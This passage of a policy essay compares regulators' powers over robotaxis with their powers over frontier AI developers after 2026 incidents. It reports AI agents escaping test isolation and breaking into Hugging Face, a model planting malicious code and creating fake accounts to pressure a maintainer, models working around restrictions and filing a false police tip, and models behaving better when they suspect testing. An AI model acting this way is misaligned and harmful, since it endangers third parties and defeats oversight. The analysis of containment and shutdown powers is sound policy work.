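OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but now wants it strengthened. On August 21 it asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. An expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,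 2026) thought such rules could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford.

The proposal would cover the attack on Hugging Face but might not cover the warning signs. The message board and the first unauthorized internet access in May were failures of OpenAI's own controls and didn't necessarily threaten anyone else's confidential information at the time. A rule limited to threats to third parties might therefore not apply until the agents were already close to another company's systems.

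Senator Scott Wiener and the lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois laws urged companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent verification (*Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Wiener's office). Such a pact might do more than an incident report, but it depends on competitors agreeing to it.

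### The same five questions for Cruise and OpenAI

The times below run from Cruise's crash on October 2, 2023, and from the end of the hacking at Hugging Face on July 13, 2026.

| Question | Cruise | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did authorities learn of it? | NHTSA heard from Cruise the next day; the DMV learned of the dragging from another department within 11 days | Hugging Face had told law enforcement by day 3; OpenAI announced its role on day 8 |
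| Did they get the evidence? | The DMV had the full video after 11 days | California issued a subpoena after about 11 weeks and alleged in November that OpenAI was still withholding details |
| Did they stop the activity? | The DMV suspended the driverless permits after 22 days | No order; OpenAI began stopping the tests on day 6 |
| Did they require a correction? | Cruise filed a recall after about five weeks, and the DMV controlled its return in California | No order; OpenAI made its own changes, and California asked a court to require more after about four months |
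| Did they punish the company? | Three penalties after roughly 8, 12 and 13 months | None by early December; California has been seeking penalties since November 16 |

OpenAI stopped its tests sooner after the harm than the DMV stopped Cruise. Four months without a penalty isn't unusually slow, since Cruise didn't pay its first fine until the following summer. The two cases differ much more on evidence than on speed, and most on who controls what happens next. Cruise needed the DMV's agreement to put driverless cars back on the road, whereas OpenAI can restart its research when its own managers are satisfied, unless a court intervenes.

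OpenAI's mistake in July is a good reason to worry about that arrangement. The security team fixed the problems it knew about, the company resumed testing, and the agents escaped again almost immediately. Before allowing the tests to resume, an outside authority could have asked what the agents had been doing on the server, though it might not have understood the danger any better than OpenAI did.

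### If OpenAI had needed a permit

A permit that covered only public release would have done very little. OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved, so that model would have had no permit to lose. The state might have pressured OpenAI by threatening ChatGPT's permit, but carrying out the threat would have disrupted millions of people's use of a product that had safeguards the tests left out.

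A testing permit, which Cruise also needed, would have been more useful. If California had issued OpenAI a permit to test models with advanced hacking abilities, on terms like the DMV's, it could have suspended the permit on July 21 and allowed a restart only with better isolation, monitoring of every test and a convincing explanation of how the agents got out. The suspension would not have protected Hugging Face, since the agents had finished there eight days earlier and OpenAI had already begun stopping the runs.

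The state would also have had more power to get evidence. With a permit at stake, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to answer fully in July or August.

An equivalent of the DMV's operational restrictions might also have helped before the break-in. A regulator could have allowed most research to continue while banning hacking tests on computers with any route to the internet, and it could have made monitoring a condition of the permit. But OpenAI had tested and validated its isolated environment before the incident, and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. A regulator reviewing a safety case in advance might well have approved the same setup.

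Even if a regulator could have suspended a permit, its hardest problem would still have been learning in time that it had reason to. If OpenAI had been required to report containment failures within five days, as NHTSA requires for serious crashes, its internal team's observations in late May could have led to a report by early June, about a month before the attack. This assumes that the team would have recognized the event as reportable, which is uncertain because the information didn't reach the right leaders inside the company.

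Location would have been another problem. A robotaxi company has to put its cars on San Francisco's streets to operate there, but OpenAI could run the same tests on computers in another state, and the agents could still attack a company in California. If agents had copied the model's weights to machines elsewhere, suspending OpenAI's permit wouldn't have shut down those copies. Neither a suspension nor a new condition would have paid for Hugging Face's repairs.

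### The British test that reached a real project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), says that no harm resulted.

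The test ran with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, but when researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which may partly explain their better results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

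The British government could change or stop the test because its own institute was running it. But the institute is a research body, not a regulator, so it couldn't order Anthropic to retrain or withdraw the model. It could publish its findings and refuse to run similar tests without better isolation.

California probably couldn't have required a report under SB 53. Nobody was injured, and the law's deception category covers deception of the developer, but Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer in a test that another organization ran. The EU's AI Office could request information from Anthropic, but the dispute over whether the AI Act covers testing could hinder any order to change the model.

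A robotaxi permit would at least identify a company responsible for the test. In this case, Anthropic made the model, and the institute controlled its internet access and safeguards. Restricting Anthropic's permit would have punished the wrong organization if the fault lay mainly in the test setup, while restricting the institute wouldn't have fixed the problem if it was the model's tendency to attack third parties.

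### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

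In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

SB 53 almost certainly didn't require Anthropic to report the tip to California. The tip caused no known injury, and nothing public suggests the model deceived Anthropic in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The police could investigate and ask for records, but laws against false reports generally apply only to a person who knows the report is false. The agencies could also try to block Anthropic's systems from their websites, but this wouldn't correct the model or protect other sites.

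The FTC had better access to evidence because it was already investigating Anthropic. The agency would have needed a consent order or a win in court to make the company cut its tests off from the internet, and Anthropic had already made that change itself.

A robotaxi operator, by contrast, has only 72 hours to send the DMV a notice of noncompliance from the police. But the officer and the company both know about the notice from the start, whereas nobody told Anthropic in July that its model had filed a false tip. A similar 72-hour rule, starting when Anthropic discovered the tip, would have shortened only the delay after discovery. To shorten the delay before discovery, an authority would have to require the company to check what its agents were doing on other people's websites.

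## Does the difference come from existing powers or from a judgment about risk?

In November 2026, California took Waymo off its freeways over incidents that hurt nobody. The state had no comparable way to stop OpenAI's tests after OpenAI's agents broke into another company. This difference could be due to the powers the state already had (the institutional explanation) or to how officials weighed the dangers (the risk-judgment explanation).

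The two explanations differ most clearly in what they predict about worried officials. If existing powers decide the outcome, a worried official without a specific power would do little. If judgments about risk decide it, that official would find some other power to use, and a worried legislature would create one. The existing-powers explanation also predicts that robotaxis will mostly fall under laws written for other purposes, and that an agency will act differently once it gets a new power. The risk-judgment explanation predicts that people who reject stronger powers over AI will give reasons related to danger.

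### Where the powers over cars came from

NHTSA's powers to demand crash reports from robotaxi operators and oversee their recalls clearly come from existing law. Nobody had to decide first that robotaxis were especially dangerous. Congress passed the federal vehicle safety law in 1966, when about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. The law covers risks from the "design, construction or performance of motor vehicles", as the NTSB quotes it. Nobody in Congress was thinking about software that drives, but the wording is broad enough to include it.

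But regulators don't always use the powers they have. The 1966 law also lets NHTSA set minimum standards for how vehicles perform. When the NTSB reported in 2019 on a fatal crash involving an Uber test car, NHTSA had set no standard for automated driving and was relying on voluntary guidance.

California's permits, by contrast, come from a law passed in 2012, when nobody could buy or hail a driverless car. In that law, SB 1298 by Alex Padilla, lawmakers acknowledged that the state neither banned nor specifically regulated autonomous vehicles. They could have left it that way, but they told the DMV to write rules. The DMV issued its first testing rules in 2014, according to the California State Assembly.

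So the legislature chose to create the permit power, and did so before there was any record of harm. It's much less clear that the choice reflected fear. It looks more like lawmakers welcomed the technology but set conditions on it. They also wrote that they wanted to encourage it, Google supported the bill, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it at Google's headquarters.

Those conditions were easy to impose because the legislature only had to add to the duties of an existing agency, the DMV. Its 2024 attempt to regulate AI models would have required it to set up a new body.

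### The veto of SB 1047

Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047 that year. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance, update the law's scope and set standards for mandatory outside audits. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offense. For a model with $100 million in training computing costs, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

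The bill would have required companies to be able to shut down models they directly control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), but it would not have created a permit. No official would have approved a model before its release, and the attorney general would still have needed a judge to stop one. The veto therefore explains only part of the gap, because California would have had less power over OpenAI than over Waymo even if Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the bill.

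In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to cover. He wrote that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He complained that coverage did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and he worried about curtailing innovation in California, which he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

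Newsom agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He did not say that the risk was small. Taken at face value, his message shows that he chose to leave a gap because he disliked the proposed way of filling it.

Many people didn't take Newsom's stated reason for the veto at face value. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, pointed out that a bill covering smaller models as well would have been even more likely to get a veto, and attributed the decision to some mix of worry about the industry, successful lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions. The point about a broader bill is persuasive, since Newsom had earlier warned that SB 1047 might have a chilling effect, but it doesn't show which of the other motives mattered. If the motive was lobbying or ambition, the veto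 was still a choice, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous Newsom thought the models were.

A clearer judgment about risk came from Congress. Eight of California's representatives intervened against the bill, a step Pho calls unusual. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, had told Senator Scott Wiener that the bill focused on extreme and hypothetical scenarios and neglected harms AI was already causing, such as deepfakes and discrimination. Her objection is close to what we would expect if the difference came from a judgment about risk, but she was comparing one kind of AI harm with another, and hardly anyone in the debate seems to have compared frontier models with robotaxis.

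### What the legislature removed from SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts, whose report shaped SB 53. They advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that models add beyond that already posed by older technology such as search engines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the resulting bill "very light-touch".

The bill became less strict as it moved through the legislature. Besides lowering the penalties and narrowing the definition of an incident, lawmakers made several other changes that the committee says were meant to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and barred local governments from adopting their own rules on frontier models. They also removed the attorney general's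 power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

That last change is hard to explain by existing institutions alone. California already had an attorney general, who was about to get a modest version of the DMV's flexible authority over robotaxis to use with AI developers, and the legislature deliberately removed that power.

The committee's analysis also gives some idea of how lawmakers saw the danger. It describes considerable disagreement among experts about loss of control over AI, partly because the evidence was limited, though growing. This supports the risk-judgment explanation, but it points more to uncertainty about the risk than to its size.

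*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, Newsom told agencies to draft rules that revive the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed. California hadn't acquired an AI regulator in the two years since his veto, so a change in institutions can't explain his shift, but the incidents probably can. This is fairly good evidence that officials' views about danger affect which powers they want, though an order to draft rules doesn't yet let anyone switch off a model.

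### The same robotaxi in Arizona and Texas

Waymo runs similar cars and software in several states under the same federal law, but not all of those states are as strict as California. This suggests that the technology itself isn't the reason robotaxis get strict treatment.

In December 2016, Arizona's transportation department boasted that there were "no special permits or licensing required" to test self-driving cars in the state, according to Phoenix New Times' *Arizona Will No Longer Be the Wild West for Testing Self-Driving Cars*. Governor Doug Ducey had set up an oversight committee the year before, but it met only twice. A member later told federal investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

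Since March 2018, a company that runs cars in Arizona with nobody inside has had to give the state a written statement that the cars meet federal standards, can obey traffic law, can stop safely if the system fails, and are registered and insured. The NTSB found that the Arizona Department of Transportation had no process for verifying these statements. The legislature put most of this system into law in 2021, according to the department's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

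Texas required no state permit until recently. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new regulations introduce licensing, emergency response plans and closer oversight after incidents in which robotaxis blocked first responders. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) links the new rules to a Waymo that tried to go the wrong way on a Houston carpool lane in March and another that drove into floodwater in April. The legislature passed the law in 2025, so those two incidents can't have caused it, but they may have made it more popular.

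All three states had a department that registered cars and licensed drivers long before robotaxis, so having one can't explain why California required permits from 2014 and Texas only from 2026. The difference came from what lawmakers and governors wanted, which is fairly strong evidence that choices matter within robotaxi regulation. It is much weaker evidence about the gap between robotaxi and AI regulation, because a legislature that wants to be strict can do so more easily when a department already exists.

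Six Waymos drove past construction-zone ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026. Arizona doesn't appear to have ordered the company off any road, though it arguably could have. The Alternative Fuels Data Center, a federal database, summarizes the 2018 order as allowing the state to suspend or revoke permission if a company violates any applicable law. Phoenix New Times describes a narrower power, to send a cease-and-desist letter to a company that fails to file its statement. If the broader reading is right, Arizona had the power and chose not to use it. But Waymo had restricted its own freeway driving, so Arizona had little left to order.

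### The same developer in Europe and America

OpenAI offers much the same models in Europe as in the United States. The European Commission can ask a company to withdraw a model and fine it if it refuses, while American officials mostly have to persuade a judge. The EU had no AI regulator either when it began writing the AI Act. It created the AI Office and gave the Commission powers over general-purpose models, mostly in negotiations after ChatGPT became popular.

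This is strong evidence that the lack of American powers wasn't inevitable. A legislature without an AI agency can set one up. But the difference doesn't show that Europeans think AI is more dangerous. EU lawmakers may have been more worried, and they also had better existing law to build on. They could copy decades of product safety law, including procedures for withdrawal and recall, and the Commission was used to fining technology companies under competition law.

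The EU also treats cars more strictly than models. A manufacturer there needs official approval for a new type of car before selling it, whereas a developer can release a model without approval. The same gap has appeared in two quite different legal systems. Europeans and Americans may both find crashes less acceptable than AI incidents, but a simpler explanation is that both started regulating cars long before frontier models existed.

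So far, stronger powers haven't led to stricter action. California has sued OpenAI despite having weaker powers than the Commission, which has only asked questions, though its powers are still new.

### Cars that need no robotaxi permit

Driver-assistance systems allow a comparison within California. Tesla sells cars that can steer, brake and change lanes by themselves as long as a human keeps watching. The owner needs an ordinary license but no permit from the DMV's autonomous vehicle program, because California's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes systems that need a human's active control or monitoring.

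The amount of harm doesn't explain where that line falls. In 2024 NHTSA closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. Robotaxi companies have reported two deaths since 2021. These totals can't show which technology is safer, because Autopilot has driven vastly more miles and a human was supposed to be in charge. But if regulators simply got stricter as deaths increased, they would surely require permits for driver assistance by now.

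The institutional explanation fits this case better. A driver-assistance car has a licensed driver, whom the state can still hold responsible under the old system with a fine or by taking them off the road. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so the permit makes the company answerable instead. Lawmakers may also have judged the risk to be lower when a human is watching, though research on bored drivers gives reasons to doubt that.

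The DMV has used its existing powers against Tesla. In 2022 it accused the company of violating its advertising rules for manufacturers and dealers by misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 it held off on a 30-day suspension of Tesla's sales license to give the company time to fix its marketing. The department was worried about safety but ended up arguing about product names, as the institutional explanation would predict.

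### Uber in Arizona

Uber tested this boundary in December 2016, when it put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without a permit. It argued that it didn't need one because a person was monitoring each car. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registration of 16 cars. Uber moved them to Arizona within days, and Ducey publicly welcomed the company.

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's Volvos killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Phone records showed that the human operator's phone had been streaming a television program for the whole trip. The NTSB also found that Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, and had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

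Uber stopped its tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto right after the crash (Fortune, 2018). Eight days later, Ducey directed the transportation department to suspend Uber's testing in Arizona. In a letter to the company's chief executive, he called the police video of the crash "disturbing and alarming", according to The Express Tribune.

Governor Ducey had no California-style permit to revoke. Uber hadn't filed a written statement, because Arizona's order required one only for cars with nobody inside. Although Ducey had spent years courting the industry, he stopped the company in about a week, while the DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise. This goes against the institutional prediction that an alarmed official without a specific power will do little.

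The case is weaker evidence than it first appears, though, because Uber had already stopped, so nobody found out whether the suspension would have survived a legal challenge. Arizona also lacked a detailed permit system, but Ducey could give orders to a department that controls what drives on the state's roads, which is the more basic power that such a system depends on. Newsom has no department that controls what OpenAI runs on its own servers.

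The death led to an order against one company, but it didn't persuade Arizona to adopt permits. The NTSB recommended that states require an application for testing, including a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. Three years after the death, Arizona's legislature kept the written statements instead. The Arizona State Senate's summary of the 2021 law lists a plan for dealing with police, the company's own assurances and a cease-and-desist power.

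### Other causes

The Uber case suggests that control of public roads might matter more than an agency's age or anyone's view of the danger. States own or manage most of the roads that robotaxis use, and they have always decided who may drive there. California requires permits only on public roads, so a company can test on a private track without one. Frontier developers do most of their work on private computers and reach their customers through private networks. Control of roads is probably the best of the rival explanations, and it's close to the institutional one. It also explains why even lenient Arizona could act quickly, which an explanation based on specialized agencies can't. But it can't explain the AI Act, since the EU doesn't own the computers that models run on.

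The difference could also come from how easily causation can be proved. Easier proof surely makes crash lawsuits simpler than chatbot lawsuits, but it does less to explain which activities regulators can stop. OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so causation was hardly in doubt, and California still couldn't suspend the tests. The DMV acted against Waymo in November, before the company's cars had injured anyone in a construction zone, so it didn't need to prove what had caused an injury.

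Lobbying affected the AI laws. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The Assembly committee had approved an earlier version of SB 53 by ten votes to none before lawmakers narrowed it, so the narrowing wasn't needed to win over the committee. Winshell blames tech industry lobbying. But robotaxi companies also lobby, and Google's parent company owns Waymo. Lobbying could explain the difference only if it worked better for AI than for robotaxis in the same state capital. It may well, because it's easier to defeat a new power than to repeal an old one. If that's the reason, lobbying adds to the effect of existing institutions and isn't really a separate cause.

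Competition with China, often cited as a reason to regulate AI lightly, probably matters in Washington but explains the gap poorly, because officials make the same argument about cars. When he announced the looser crash-reporting order in 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the United States was in a race with China to innovate. Newsom discussed innovation and national security in his veto message but never mentioned China. The Chinese government can suspend a public chatbot, so competition evidently doesn't force a country to give up that power.

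### Old powers as old judgments

A defender of the risk-judgment explanation could object that regulators' existing powers came from an earlier judgment about risk. Congress passed the 1966 law because it thought cars were killing too many people, and that judgment is why NHTSA can oversee a robotaxi recall today.

Regulators' existing powers over cars do reflect a judgment about risk. But Congress made that judgment in 1966, about cars with human drivers and, often, no seat belts. It wasn't comparing robotaxis with frontier models or anything else. If someone had proved in 2020 that driving software was perfectly safe, the recall law would still have covered it. An old judgment about risk can therefore lead to strict regulation of a new technology whose risks nobody has judged.

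The objection is stronger for powers that lawmakers keep renewing. California's legislature chose to cover autonomous vehicles in 2012, and in 2024 it let emergency officials order them out of an area. The DMV added operational restrictions in April 2026 after robotaxis blocked fire engines. Each of these decisions responded to driverless cars in particular. The institutional explanation therefore works best for recalls and federal crash reports. It also explains why the DMV handles permits, but the decision to require them at all must have rested on some view about risk, public acceptance or both.

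The judgments about AI are recent and well documented, and few of those involved said the risk was acceptable. Newsom wanted a different kind of law, the Assembly committee thought the evidence was thin, and opponents feared for the industry. Lawmakers seem to have left the gap open knowingly, but little in the record suggests they thought AI was safer than robotaxis.

### From strict enforcement to low tolerance

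California restricts robotaxis but not frontier models. Without looking at the history, we can't tell whether this is because Californians, or at least their officials, are less tolerant of the risk from robotaxis.

The best-known academic version of this reasoning is *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), by Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles. Starr assumed that societies arrive by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between a technology's risks and benefits, so the risks people live with should show what they're willing to accept. From American accident figures, Starr concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones that offer the same benefit.

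Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk doesn't explain very well why robotaxis get stricter treatment, because robotaxis and frontier AI both impose risks on bystanders. Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with robotaxis, and Hugging Face never agreed to let OpenAI's agents into its servers.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues rejected Starr's assumption. They asked 76 people in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how safe each ought to be. The participants generally thought current risks were too high. If people live with a risk they want reduced, its persistence doesn't show that they accept it.

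Texas may be a recent example of a state whose rules suggested more public tolerance for risk than there was. Until shortly before the poll reported by Ardary (2026) in *Poll*, the state had some of the lightest robotaxi rules in the country. The poll found that Texans support autonomous vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

An agency's enforcement record can also mislead about which risks it considers greatest. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that NHTSA moved from writing safety standards toward recalls in the 1970s because courts had made standards hard to defend while readily upholding recalls. The agency hadn't concluded that defects were a bigger danger than poor design.

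What an outsider sees depends on at least three things. The authority has to learn of an incident, have the legal power to act and be willing to use it. Only willingness has much to do with tolerance. A rough formula is:

orders = incidents × share detected × share within the authority's power × share in which it chooses to act

The following numbers are invented for illustration. They describe two authorities that are equally willing to act and face the same number of equally serious incidents.

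| | Robotaxis | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents in a year | 100 | 100 |
| Share the authority learns of | 90% | 30% |
| Share of those it has the power to stop | 80% | 10% |
| Share of those in which it chooses to act | 50% | 50% |
| Orders issued | 36 | 1.5 |

The robotaxi authority issues 24 times as many orders as the AI authority, although the two are equally tolerant of risk. Even if the AI authority acted every time it could, it would issue only three orders, a twelfth of the robotaxi authority's total. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the AI authority hardly cared about the risk.

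An authority's willingness to act depends partly on how drastic its powers are. The DMV negotiated with Cruise in August 2023, when its only formal option was suspension, but it restricted Waymo in November 2026, when it had a milder option. The DMV may also have become less tolerant after what happened with Cruise. But the new option alone could have produced the difference, which would fit the explanation based on existing powers.

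The clearest evidence of a regulator's willingness to act comes when it knows about an incident, has the power to stop the activity and has to decide whether to use it. Car regulators have faced that decision several times, and their decisions have varied a good deal. American AI regulators have barely faced it, so their lack of orders is almost no evidence of how much risk they would tolerate. The legislatures' refusals are better evidence, but only of the legislatures' own tolerance. The European AI Office is the first Western regulator with both detailed knowledge of a frontier incident and a specific power to restrict models, though lawyers disagree about whether that power covers a test. If the Office decides that it does and still orders nothing, that will be stronger evidence of tolerance for risk than all the American inaction so far.

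## Would robotaxi-style powers work on frontier developers?

By December 2026, lawmakers in Sacramento and Washington had proposed several of the powers that American officials lacked when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The most prominent, often called a kill switch, is the power to shut down a dangerous model. It resembles the DMV's power to suspend a robotaxi permit, but the AI proposals are much vaguer about who would decide when a model could return to service. Much of the DMV's leverage over Cruise and Waymo came from deciding when they could resume.

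### What California might add

Governor Newsom's executive order of September 18 asked experts to consider a kill switch but didn't create one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The Government Operations Agency and Cal OES had until November 16 to recommend changes to state law, and Kuang reported that their recommendations could be the basis for a special legislative session. Newsom also appointed four outside advisers. One idea under consideration was to embed independent reviewers in frontier companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

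Under the recommendations, released on November 18, the state would set baseline safety standards and require outside testing at every stage of a model's training, development and use. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) gives the full list.

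Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days, and more kinds of incident would count. They would also have to show that they can shut down their large systems. The state could use its own shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

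If that condition becomes law, California could shut down only companies that refuse to act, a much narrower power than the DMV's. OpenAI stopped its tests without an order, so the state couldn't have used the power, and OpenAI could have restarted the tests whenever it liked. Waymo didn't refuse to act either, but its fixes failed. The power wouldn't cover companies that cooperate but get it wrong, which was the more common problem in 2026.

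Newsom has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law appears to let an official act on a model after an incident, but these assessors and auditors could check whether a company has fixed the problem. The November recommendations would also require the auditors to hold a state license that California could revoke. This license is the closest thing in the package to a robotaxi permit, although the auditor would hold it instead of the developer.

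The November recommendations are not yet law. Legislators can propose bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

### What Congress might add

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, relies mainly on safety frameworks and penalties. A developer that broke the draft's safety requirements could owe up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a full year of maximum fines would equal about two days of its revenue.

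On July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Officials would learn more after an incident, but the summary includes no power to stop a model. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models and was pushing for a committee session in September.

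Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues unveiled a much stronger bill the same day. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government could also restrict a model without shutting it down (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). That option is closer to what the DMV did to Waymo.

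Lieu's bill would apply to systems the department deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill could cover an experimental model before it hurt anyone, whereas three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. But an official could also make a case against almost any frontier model based on what it might do.

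In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the text still wasn't public and that the negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would get or who would run the safety tests. The power to block releases, like a release permit, would have done little about the Hugging Face intrusion, because the model behind most of it was unreleased.

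Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published another plan on November 19, an outline for a bipartisan safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). How strong any such plan is depends on details that usually come with the bill text, such as which agency can act, what evidence it needs, and who hears the appeal. A power to order corrections would be closer to a vehicle recall than to a kill switch. Regulators would probably also use it more often, since most faults don't justify shutting down a whole service.

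Federal bills could also take powers away from California. For three years, the June draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about their use or deployment. A California order to withdraw a public chatbot might still be allowed, but an order to stop tests inside a company or a cap on recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't be. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Losing state powers could be worthwhile if stronger federal ones replaced them, but the June draft mostly offered transparency rules, audits and fines.

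An executive order that President Trump signed in June set up federal agency reviews of new models, which are voluntary for now. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

### Partial restrictions for a model

Lawmakers can't directly copy the DMV's operational restrictions, because those govern driving. But a regulator could limit who uses a frontier model, which tools it has, how much it does without human involvement, what it can connect to, and what the developer does with it internally. The orders in this table are hypothetical.

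| Limit | Possible order | Evidence for lifting it | Who could verify compliance | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Only vetted organizations may use the model for hacking-related work | Outside testers with ordinary accounts can't get around the safeguards | Auditors with test accounts and samples of customer records | Independent researchers and small companies lose access |
| Tools | The model may write code but not run it | The model stays within its permissions in thousands of varied tasks | Anyone with an account | Programmers lose much of what they pay for |
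| Autonomy | A person must approve each purchase, message or change to an outside system | Approvers rarely have to reject a step, even when auditors plant bad ones | Auditors who sample activity logs | Agents become much slower |
| Internet access | Agents may not reach outside systems during tests | Outside specialists try to break out and fail | Network auditors and the cloud company hosting the tests | Almost none, unless the limit extends to products |
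| Internal use | The developer may not use the model to build or test its successors | The developer explains the failure and its monitoring catches planted misbehavior | Examiners inside the company | None at first, but later models may be delayed |

Companies could obey orders like these, because they have already imposed similar limits on themselves. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors, Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, and OpenAI paused some of its training. Under an order, though, a regulator would set the terms and would have to agree before the limit ended.

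A badly designed limit on users could hinder people defending against attacks. Commercial models' safeguards already got in the way of Hugging Face's own investigation, and a broad ban on hacking-related work would hinder many more defenders. Checking customers' identities would allow a more precise limit, and Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) supports expanding such checks according to risk. But these checks wouldn't stop someone who uses a stolen account.

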